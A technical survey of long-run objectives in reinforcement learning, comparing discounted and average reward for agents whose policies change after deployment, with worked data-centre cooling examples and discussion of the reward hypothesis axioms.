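# Long-run objectives for reinforcement learning agents whose policies change during deployment

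## Background: policies, rewards and why theory assumes a fixed policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its choices by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. When a task has no natural end, designers usually have the agent maximise either discounted reward, a sum of future rewards that counts later rewards less, or average reward, the reward per step over an endless run. Standard theory defines and compares both for an agent whose way of acting stays fixed. But many agents in use change, either because they keep learning after release or because developers retrain them on records of the agents' own behaviour.

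Data-centre cooling illustrates the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, classify it as a continuing task, meaning that the agent acts in one unbroken run rather than in separate episodes. The agent is the control software. The environment is everything the software acts on or reacts to, including the servers, chillers, fans and outside weather. Every few minutes the software reads the temperatures, computing load and fan speeds (the state), picks new fan and chiller settings (the action) and receives a number (the reward). The reward might be the negative of the electricity cost, with a large penalty if a server overheats.

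The usual mathematical model of this cycle is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, an expected reward r(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. Its defining assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether a real task meets this assumption depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the coolant takes an hour to warm up and the state omits its temperature, two identical readings can lead to different futures, and knowing the past would help predict which one follows. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions, and fully observed if the agent sees the whole state at every step.

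### Reward as a statement of the goal

The use of rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, a claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what this claim requires. It describes a goal as preferences over histories (the whole sequence of observations and actions so far) and over gambles between histories. Four of the requirements are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The preferences must rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, and stay the same when the same third option is mixed equally into both sides. In addition, when one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle option.

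These four axioms guarantee a utility for each history. One could define the reward at each step as the rise in utility, but that reward may depend on the entire past. A fifth axiom removes this dependence by requiring that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which is the same for every pair of histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward that depends only on the latest step, combined with the factors γ(t), reproduces them. A constant factor below 1 gives discounted reward, and a constant factor of 1 gives total or average reward.

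Some goals fail these requirements. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar reward of this sort expresses its examples of tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks and modal tasks (those about what could happen as well as what does). Preferences can also be cyclic. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability. An evaluator who prefers whichever option is better on two of the three can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of single numbers can produce that ranking. The hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals. Its axioms seem plausible for a cooling system with a price on electricity and a price on overheating. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the agent's own goals from those of its designer,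 and a designer can change her mind during deployment.

### Policies, learning rules and updates

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Run the fans at full speed whenever the hottest server passes 30 °C" could be part of one. A policy is stationary, or fixed, if the rule stays the same throughout operation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy may choose among several at random. The action probabilities of a history-dependent policy may vary with everything that has happened so far. Stationary policies are the special case in which these probabilities depend only on the current state. A controller that slows the fans after a week without alarms is history-dependent if the state contains no record of alarms.

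A learning agent uses its past, so it belongs in the history-dependent class. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent by a set of policies and a learning rule (σ), which determines from the agent's history which policy in the set it uses next. In the paper's example, the policies are the possible weight settings of one neural network, and the learning rule is a training method such as gradient descent, which changes the weights as experience comes in. It is correct to say both that the agent follows one policy from the set at any moment and that it follows a single history-dependent policy, which includes the switching, over its whole run. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many descriptions in terms of a set and a learning rule, so "the policy changed" has a definite meaning only once the set is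 specified. The natural choice is the set of representable policies, which are the stationary policies that the agent's limited memory or network can express.

Developers often turn off learning when they release an agent. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this train-then-fix. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo played their famous matches with frozen policies. Freezing a policy sometimes has no downside. For example, a checkers program that provably plays perfectly cannot win more by learning.

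In other systems the policy does change, but who or what changes it varies. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a program deployed in 2021 to match drivers with riders updated its own value estimates from the outcomes of its matches. The developers of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code edits, release a model, train on users' responses to its suggestions and release again, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Elsewhere, engineers retrain a policy only when its performance falls below an acceptable level. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining also fits the definition of a learning rule, since it turns a history into a new policy, but they object that people outside the agent decide when and how it happens.

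The term *policy update* covers all these cases, but they differ in how well an agent can forecast them. An agent could in principle account for its own learning rule when it estimates future rewards. It has much less information when the next change depends on a decision its developers will make next month.

The literature uses the word *stationary* for policies, state distributions and environments. A stationary policy is a rule that does not change. A stationary distribution describes the effects of such a rule. Under mild conditions, a data centre run forever by one policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state, say 70% cool, 25% warm and 5% hot. These shares are the policy's long-run state distribution, d_π, and they stay constant even though the temperature varies from minute to minute. A stationary environment is one whose transition probabilities and rewards do not change.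 A fixed policy in a building whose chillers are wearing out is therefore a stationary policy in a non-stationary environment. If the agent keeps learning, the distribution of temperatures may drift even in a building that does not change.

Whether an environment counts as stationary also depends on what the state includes. Each match that Lyft's program makes moves a driver across the city, which changes the program's later options. Behdin and colleagues class this as non-stationarity that the agent induces. But if the state includes every driver's position, the same move is an ordinary transition in an unchanging MDP.

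### Why remembering more cannot help in a known MDP

The classical theorem states that in a finite, fully observed MDP, some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every history-dependent one. It holds for both discounted and average reward, and *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites it as well known for both. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove the discounted case. The proof relies on the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The following outline applies to any starting state and any policy, including history-dependent ones.

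1. Let ν(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with weight γᵗ on a visit at step t.
2. The policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) · ν(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same weighted visits therefore earn the same, whatever reasons each has for its actions.
3. Build a memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_b ν(s, b), the share of visits to s in which the original policy chose a.
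4. This new policy has the same weighted visits as the original. In an MDP the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the starting state and the action shares together determine how much traffic flows into every state. The traffic equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, and both policies satisfy them.
5. Memoryless policies thus reach every value that policies with memory reach from that start. Among memoryless policies, choosing in each state an action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted best future value gives one deterministic policy that is best from every starting state at once.

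For example, suppose a warm room stays warm under either of two fan settings, one worth 1 unit of reward per step and the other 2. A controller with memory alternates between them, starting with the setting worth 1. With γ = 0.9, its weighted visits are 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26 for that setting and 0.9 + 0.729 + … ≈ 4.74 for the other, so it earns about 5.26 + 2 × 4.74 ≈ 14.74. A memoryless controller that picks the two settings at random with probabilities 0.526 and 0.474 has the same weighted visits in expectation, and so the same expected reward. Always using the better setting earns 20.

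The two controllers have the same weighted visits but different sequences of actions, since the random one will sometimes repeat a setting. The match also depends on γ (at γ = 0.5 the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3) and, as RL Theory stresses, on the starting state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove the matching result in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, with online-updated policies specifically in mind. So even a learner's discounted reward in a given MDP equals that of some fixed policy, but constructing that policy requires first working out how the learner will behave.

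For average reward, the comparison uses long-run shares of time instead of weighted visits. Colaço Carr and colleagues review the version in Martin Puterman's textbook, which assumes that each stationary deterministic policy eventually keeps the agent within a single group of recurring states. Under that assumption, stationary policies can achieve every set of long-run shares that history-dependent policies can. This result leaves out some history-dependent policies, which have no long-run shares because their running averages never settle. The single-group assumption is not needed to guarantee an optimal stationary policy. *Data-Driven Optimization of Directed Information over Discrete Alphabets* (2023) states that one exists for any average-reward MDP with finitely many states.

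The theorem requires the objective to be a plain expected sum or average. In *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the objective also depends on how much the total reward varies, so the best policy must keep track of the rewards already earned. The theorem also compares policies in a known MDP. An agent that does not yet know how the building responds to its fans needs its history to find out, although once it knew the best policy, it could follow it without that history.

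Standard theory treats learning as a phase that ends. Abel and colleagues describe the usual view as one in which the agent finds an optimal policy and can then stop learning. Naik and colleagues accordingly define average reward only for stationary policies.

### When a fixed policy can stand for the agent

Using one fixed policy to represent an agent's long-run behaviour rests on five conditions.

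1. The agent can represent the best policy. A table with an entry for every state and action can express any stationary policy. A network much smaller than the task usually cannot, and the policy whose existence the theorem guarantees may then lie outside the set that the agent can search.

2. The agent keeps each policy long enough to show its long-run behaviour. The distribution d_π belongs to a policy that runs forever. If a building takes two days to settle after a change of cooling policy and the agent changes policy every hour, the long-run shares of any one policy may say little about the temperatures the servers experience.

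3. The agent's forecasts use the policy it will in fact follow. The value of an action includes the rewards of later actions, so it depends on the policy that will choose them. An agent that expects to keep its present policy can misjudge today's action if an update arrives tomorrow.

4. The environment and the reward do not respond to deployment. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content. The reward can move as well, when regulators or owners revise what they want from a system already in use.

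5. Mistakes are reversible. In a communicating MDP the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy, so a bad early policy costs some reward and closes off nothing for good. Many production systems lack this property, as Behdin and colleagues point out, because of irreversible failures, shutdowns and users who leave and never return.

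## Discounted reward and the preferences it expresses

The discounted value of a policy π in a state s is the expected total of all rewards from s onwards if the agent follows π forever, with a weight that shrinks by the factor γ for each step of delay:

v_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward t steps after the visit to s. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

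The sum has infinitely many terms, but one can turn it into a relation between neighbouring states.

1. Separate the first reward from the rest: r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).
2. The bracket is again a discounted sum. It starts one step later, from whatever state s′ the agent has reached.
3. In an MDP the future depends on the past only through s′, and π is the same rule at step 1 as at step 0. Given s′, the expected value of the bracket is therefore v_π(s′).

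The result is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v_π(s′)]

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Suppose a cooling policy earns a reward of 2 per step while a room is cool and 1 while it is warm. A cool room has a 10% chance of turning warm at each step, and a warm room stays warm. With γ = 0.9, the warm state's value satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so it is 10. The cool state's value satisfies v = 2 + 0.9(0.9v + 0.1 × 10), so it is about 15.3.

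Step 3 relies on the policy being fixed. If an update arrives between time steps 0 and 1, the bracket still has an expected value, but it is the new policy's value at s′, not v_π(s′). Discounted reward still makes sense for an agent whose policy changes, but the Bellman equation for a single π does not describe that agent.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. A little under two thirds of the total weight falls on the first 1/(1−γ) steps. The table assumes a cooling controller that acts every five minutes.

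| γ | Effective horizon | In clock time | Weight of a reward one day away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 50 minutes | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.055 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 3.5 days | 0.75 |

When γ is near 1, small changes in it have large effects. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. The horizon for a given γ also depends on the length of a step. If engineers switch the controller from five-minute to one-minute steps and leave γ at 0.99, the horizon drops to 1 hour 40 minutes. They would need a γ of about 0.998 to keep the old horizon.

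### What the discount factor may stand for

There are at least four reasons to set γ below 1, and they disagree about whether γ is part of the goal.

An owner may actually prefer earlier rewards to later ones. For example, a firm that can earn interest on money has a reason to prefer a saving today to the same saving next year. In that case γ is part of the goal, just as the price of electricity is, and a designer can get either wrong. People also differ in how patient they are. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who need not discount the future at the same rate.

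Discounting can also represent a chance of termination. Suppose that after each step the system shuts down with probability 1−γ and earns nothing afterwards. The probability that it is still running at step t is γᵗ, so its expected undiscounted total reward is the sum of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t, which is the discounted value. The effective horizon is then the expected lifetime. This is a good reason to discount when the risk is real, but it rarely supports the values in use. A γ of 0.999 with five-minute steps would mean that the operators expect the cooling system to last three and a half days. A fixed γ also requires the risk to be constant and outside the agent's control. If servers are more likely to fail in a hot room, the discount has to depend on the temperature.

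Discounting is also mathematically convenient. Naik and colleagues note that the sum of rewards over an endless run can grow to infinity, and that discounting keeps it bounded. If every reward has magnitude at most R, every discounted value has magnitude at most R/(1−γ). But any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite, so the need for finite sums is no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.999.

Finally, designers may treat γ as a tuning parameter: they want a high total reward over a long run, and discount during training only because it makes learning easier. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A lower γ gives less weight to delayed consequences, but it also limits the build-up of errors in value estimates. The paper gives 0.99 and 0.995 as the usual settings.

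In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor γ is a setting of the training method, but it also expresses the designers' preference for brevity. The paper applies discounting to language models that solve mathematics problems, so that a correct answer earns less the longer the reasoning before it. It proves, for restricted classes of policies, that when γ is close enough to 1, some optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest expected answers. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, the language model Phi-4 got 51% right after undiscounted training, with an average answer length of 1,134, and 61% right after discounted training, with an average length of 716. The paper's general claim is only that discounting shortens answers while accuracy stays level.

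### A task in which γ decides the policy

Naik and colleagues use a small MDP to show how much can depend on γ. The agent's only decision is whether to go left or right in state 0, and each choice starts a loop that leads back to state 0. The left loop gives a reward of +1 on its first step, and the right loop gives +2 on its last. If both loops take five steps, always going right earns 400 in 1,000 steps, while always going left earns 200.

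The Bellman equation gives the discounted value of each policy in state 0. Always going left has value L = 1 + γ⁵L, so L = 1/(1−γ⁵). Always going right has value R = 2γ⁴ + γ⁵R, so R = 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). Going right is better exactly when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ > 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.841.

| γ | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 |

With γ = 0.8, the agent makes the same comparison each time it returns to state 0 and always goes left. Whether this is a mistake depends on why γ is 0.8. If the system has a 20% chance of shutting down after each step, the agent keeps running long enough to collect the +2 only 41% of the time, and going left earns more on average. An owner who is that impatient should also be satisfied. But if the designers chose 0.8 to keep the sums finite or to make training stable, they have given up half the reward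 for a reason unrelated to the task. Naik and colleagues conclude that for algorithms that pick the action with the highest discounted value, γ changes the problem the agent solves.

A γ that is high enough for one task may be too low for another. If both loops took 100 steps, with the +2 still on the last, the preferred loop would switch at γ = 2^(−1/99), or about 0.993, so the common setting of 0.99 would favour the left loop. Designers often do not know in advance how long the important delays are.

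### Which rankings of histories a discounted reward can reproduce

We can also start from a designer's preferences, rather than from a reward and γ, and ask whether any reward and discount factor would reproduce them. For preferences over histories, the test is whether they satisfy the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory: completeness (every pair is ranked), transitivity (no cycles), independence and continuity. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that completeness always holds, since there may be no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

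Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence and continuity with food. Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss for a banana or chocolate, provided chocolate is equally likely in both. Under continuity, if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, the coin can be weighted so that a toss for an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as a guaranteed banana.

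These four axioms guarantee that there are utilities u(h) whose expected values rank the gambles. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The fifth axiom, which removes the reward's dependence on the past, is called temporal γ-indifference. Its exact form is a condition on gambles. Write t·A for the step t followed by the history A. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

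- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Suppose t is an hour of maintenance with a reward of −1 and γ(t) = ½, and A and B have utilities 10 and 4. Then t·A has utility −1 + ½ × 10 = 4 and t·B has utility −1 + ½ × 4 = 1, so the maintenance reduces the gap from 6 to 3. The first gamble gives t·A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The second gives t·B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. Both have an expected utility of 4. The axiom would fail for a designer who thinks that an hour of maintenance halves the difference between A and B but leaves the difference between A and some third history unchanged. When γ(t) = 1, the two outcomes in each gamble are equally likely, and the designer must not care which history the maintenance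 delays, even if one is far better than the other.

The proof of the theorem is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation for the gaps then becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

so the utility of any history is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on one step only. In the other direction, if utilities follow this rule, r(t) cancels when one subtracts u(t·B) from u(t·A), and the axiom holds.

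This equation resembles the Bellman equation, but it contains no environment and no policy. To rank policies as well as histories, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces always rank at least as high. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this view natural but only one of several choices. In the two-choice task without discounting, always going right ranks strictly higher at every length from ten steps on. With γ = 0.8, always going left ranks higher at every length.

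The policies compared here may depend on the whole history, so they include agents that learn. Discounted reward can therefore rank two learning agents just as it ranks two fixed policies. Because the preferences are defined without reference to a policy, the difficulty with a changing agent is predicting its future rewards.

One objection to the axioms comes from goals with limits. Suppose an operator wants the cheapest cooling plan with at most one expected alarm a month, and ranks every plan within the limit above every plan that breaks it. Plan A has one alarm and costs 10, plan B has two alarms and costs 4, and plan C has no alarms and costs 10. The operator prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. A fair coin toss between A and C has 0.5 expected alarms and an expected cost of 10, while a fair coin toss between B and C has one expected alarm and an expected cost of 7. Both gambles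 are within the limit, so the operator prefers the cheaper one, which includes B, and this reversal violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues work through a case with the same structure. They reply that such constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal, so the theorem does not guarantee a reward for them. This is consistent, but it is little help to an operator whose regulator sets this kind of limit. Still, the reversal shows that limits on expected numbers are odd, since Plan B is unacceptable by itself but becomes acceptable because a coin toss might have led to a safer plan.

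### Goals that need more than the latest step

A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step. The simplest kind of goal divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho review a 2021 result showing that, for some such divisions, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

Consider a data centre with two fans, A and B, whose operator wants one fan to run by day and the other by night so that they wear evenly. The state records only whether it is day or night. Let D(A) be the total discounted reward from running fan A by day and N(A) the total from running it by night, and likewise for B. The two acceptable policies have values D(A) + N(B) and D(B) + N(A), and the two unacceptable ones have values D(A) + N(A) and D(B) + N(B). Each pair has the same sum, so no choice of rewards or γ can give both acceptable policies higher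 values than both unacceptable ones.

Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this kind to temporal γ-indifference, because whether B is the right fan at night depends on what happened during the day. The remedy is to record in the state which fan was used last. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a reward function cannot easily capture keeping a promise unless designers build in the right features.

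More memory does not help with every goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe outcome. Suppose a fire is such an outcome, and the operator prefers an electricity bill of 100 to one of 200. Continuity requires some gamble between a bill of 100 and a fire to be exactly as good as a bill of 200. No such gamble exists, because it would be worse than the bill of 200 with any chance of fire and better with none. If a designer uses an ordinary reward and gives fires a penalty of a million, the agent will accept a one-in-a-million risk of fire to save slightly more than 1.

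Without the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Here each list has two numbers, the first for safety and the second for everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the recursion for discounted reward carries over to these lists, with a constant γ if a version of temporal γ-indifference with a single γ holds. The drawback is that cost matters only when two plans are exactly equally safe. In their four-step example, the agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route and goes for the reward only from a state where both directions carry the same risk. A cooling system that strictly followed these preferences would use any amount of electricity to make a fire very slightly less likely.

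Another problem arises when an agent's objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023) describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The best plan is to play exactly once, but no stationary policy can follow it because the task has only one state. Since every finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy, no reward for work and play in this one-state task can reproduce the ranking.

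Pitis proves a general version. Suppose that several preferences and their combination all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that each ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as tomorrow. Suppose also that the combination ranks two options equally whenever all the separate preferences do. Then the combination must have the same discount factor as each of them, which is impossible if their discount factors differ. If Alice and Bob discount at different rates, a robot that combines their wishes in this way needs a reward that depends on the past.

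### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Even a single person's preferences may not fit a constant γ. Pitis's 2019 paper imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can drop from one path to the next one down, but it cannot climb back up. The designer gives these utilities to some of the possible walks:

| Start | Walk | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low path | Stay forever | 100 |
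| Middle path | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle path | Drop to the low path at once | 80 |
| Middle path | Take one step, then drop | 70 |
| High path | Stay forever | 50 |
| High path | Drop to the middle and then the low path at once | 70 |
| High path | Take one step, then drop twice | 60 |

Suppose some reward and a constant γ produce these numbers. Let m be the reward for a step along the middle path and h the reward for a step along the high path.

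1. On the middle path, one step followed by the walk worth 80 is worth 70, so m + 80γ = 70.
2. On the high path, one step followed by the walk worth 70 is worth 60, so h + 70γ = 60.
3. Subtracting gives m − h = 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1.
4. Staying on the middle path forever is worth m/(1−γ) and staying on the high path forever is worth h/(1−γ). The middle path must therefore be better, but the designer gave it 0 and the high path 50.

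At γ = 0.9, for instance, the two walks are worth −20 and −30. Changing the zero or unit of the utilities would not change the order. The numbers are contrived, but none of them looks irrational, and Pitis shows that they satisfy all seven of his axioms. Four of these are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which he divides slightly differently. The other three require that two policies leading to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, that preferences between plans for tomorrow do not change overnight, and that events in the very distant future make almost no difference.

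He applies the axioms to pairs of a state and a policy, where Bowling and colleagues use histories. His reason is that a history in which the agent took a risk and was lucky does not record how it would have coped with bad luck. From the axioms he derives a more general Bellman equation:

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

The discount Γ(s, a) may differ for every state and action. The policy Π may depend on the history, so it can include future learning. The term on the right is the value of what the agent actually does next. On the cliff, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path make staying there worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 and dropping after one step worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 do the same for the middle path.

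The discount γ may even be greater than 1 in places, provided that the weight of the distant future still goes to zero. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time and then drops to the low one, and that the discount for the attempt is 1.2. The plan is worth U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The value is finite because the agent is sure to slip eventually. However, Bowling and colleagues limit γ(t) to the range from 0 to 1, and a discount above 1 cannot be interpreted as a chance of survival.

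A constant γ can still be enough if only the best policy matters. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is a reward function under which the best policy stays the best and keeps its correct value, though the other policies may be ranked in the wrong order. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, dropping to the low path at once is still best, but staying on the middle path now ranks above staying on the high one. This wrong order does no harm to an agent that has found the best policy and stopped learning, but an agent that is still learning, or that cannot represent the best policy, has to choose among the other policies.

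Recent work also lets agents learn a discount for each state, but with the aim of improving learning. In AdaGamma, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to choose a discount γ(s) between 0.900 and 0.999. Training the network directly to reduce the error r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), where V is the agent's current value estimate, fails because γ(s) multiplies V(s′). The network can lower the error by making the later estimate count for less, without learning anything about the task. They instead train γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches the rewards over several steps plus a later value estimate, all computed with a separate reference discount. In a simulated navigation task, reducing the error directly produced almost the same discount everywhere, with a standard deviation across states of 0.0014, compared with 0.022 for the new method.

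Some of the performance results are stronger than others. With the training algorithm SAC, the average test reward on a simulated humanoid task rose from 5,371 with a fixed γ to 6,908. On the navigation task, the reward hardly changed, and the average safety cost fell from 52.5 ± 40.8 to 29.4 ± 18.6, but these ranges overlap widely. Wang and colleagues also report a statistically significant gain in a four-week online test on the platform of the delivery company JD Logistics. Their convergence proofs cover a finite MDP in which each state's discount stays fixed, not the case where the agent learns the discount and the values together.

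They treat γ(s) as an aid to estimation, so they do not intend a change in it to change the agent's goal, but it can still change what the agent does. In the 100-step version of the two-choice task, the preferred loop switches at a discount of about 0.993, which is within the range AdaGamma allows. If the discount network kept learning after release, the agent could switch loops even though the environment and rewards had not changed.

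## Average reward and what it leaves out

Average reward needs no discount factor, so a designer who uses it has no horizon to choose. For a fixed policy π that starts in state s, it is the limit of the expected reward per step:

r̄_π(s) = lim_{n→∞} (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{n−1}]

Every step has the same weight, so in the two-choice task the loop that pays +2 is better however long the two loops are.

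If the policy has the same long-run state distribution d_π from every start, the average is also the expected one-step reward in each state, weighted by the share of time the agent spends there:

r̄_π = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a)

The cooling policy earns 2 per step in a cool room and 1 in a warm one. This time, a warm room becomes cool again with probability 30% per step, while a cool room still turns warm with probability 10%. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so 0.1 × d(cool) = 0.3 × d(warm), where d is the fraction of time the room spends in each state. The room is therefore cool 75% of the time, and the average reward is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. This calculation doesn't involve time or the starting state, but it is valid only if the policy doesn't change.

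### Gain and bias

An agent cannot choose between actions using the average reward, or gain, alone. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) point out in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* that if the agent takes any one action and follows π afterwards, the long-run average is still that of π. The agent has to compare actions by the rewards it collects along the way. The bias, or differential value, h_π(s) measures this as the expected total of all rewards from s onwards after subtracting the gain from each.

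Gain and bias together satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation:

r̄_π + h_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h_π(s′)]

The discounted version has one unknown per state, while the average-reward version drops the factor γ and adds one more unknown, r̄_π. In the cooling example, let D be h(cool) − h(warm).

1. The equation for the cool state reduces to r̄ = 2 − 0.1D.
2. The equation for the warm state reduces to r̄ = 1 + 0.3D.
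3. Together they give D = 2.5 and r̄ = 1.75.

The equations determine only the difference between the two biases. Rojas and Lee (2025) note in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that solution methods usually find the values up to an added constant, which does not affect comparisons. Defining bias as a total fixes the constant, which gives h(cool) = 0.625 and h(warm) = −1.875 here. Over 1,000 steps, the policy's expected reward is about 1,750.6 from a cool start and 1,748.1 from a warm one.

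The running total of reward minus gain does not always converge. If rewards alternate between 0 and 2, starting with 0, the gain is 1 and the total alternates between −1 and 0. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) uses a definition of bias that averages the running totals, which gives −0.5 in this example.

To see how an agent uses the bias, suppose it can run the fans harder in a cool room, which lowers the reward by 0.1 and cuts the chance of warming from 10% to 2%. Doing this once gains 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2, a net benefit of 0.1, while the average stays at 1.75. If the agent does it in every cool room, it gains that benefit on each visit. The room is then cool 93.75% of the time, so the average rises by 0.9375 × 0.1 to about 1.844. Arda and Eryilmaz prove more generally that if two policies each run forever, the difference between their averages is the one-step benefit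 of switching, measured with the old policy's bias and weighted by the new policy's long-run state distribution.

### When the average depends on the start or on luck

A single number r̄_π describes a policy only if the starting state does not matter in the long run. Whether it matters depends on which groups of states the policy can settle in. A policy is unichain if it has exactly one group of recurring states, which it never leaves after entering. It may visit other states first, but only finitely often. An MDP is unichain if all its stationary policies are, and multichain if some stationary policy has two or more such groups.

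Suppose a valve in a new cooling system has a 50% chance of jamming permanently on its first day. If it jams, the system earns 0 per step forever, and otherwise it earns 2. The average reward then depends on the starting state, since it is 0 from the jammed state and 2 from the working state. On the first day the expected average is 1, although every system ends up averaging either 0 or 2. There is no single d_π, and the Bellman equation needs a separate gain for each state, plus the condition that a state's gain equals the expected gain of the next state.

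In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from every state to every other, so the highest achievable average reward is the same from every start. The agent can always travel to the most rewarding part of the environment, and a finite trip has no effect on the average. A particular policy may still be multichain. If a robot never uses the door between two rooms, its average depends on which room it starts in. Rojas and Lee therefore assume a unichain policy when they estimate an average and a communicating MDP when they look for the best policy.

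Designers can lose the communicating property without changing the physical environment if they add a record of the past to the state, as the goals in the previous section require. If that record is a flag for "there has been a fire", no action can clear it, so the states without the flag become unreachable once it is set. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study goals written in a formal language about endless sequences of events. They show that simply attaching such a record to a communicating MDP can make it non-communicating, and they construct records that avoid this for goals that no finite run of events can violate, such as "return to the charging station again and again".

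### Many runs and one run

The valve example shows the difference between the average reward over many copies of the system and the average reward over time in one copy. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic when the two averages are equal. They argue that expected reward is a poor objective when the averages differ and the owner cares about one machine.

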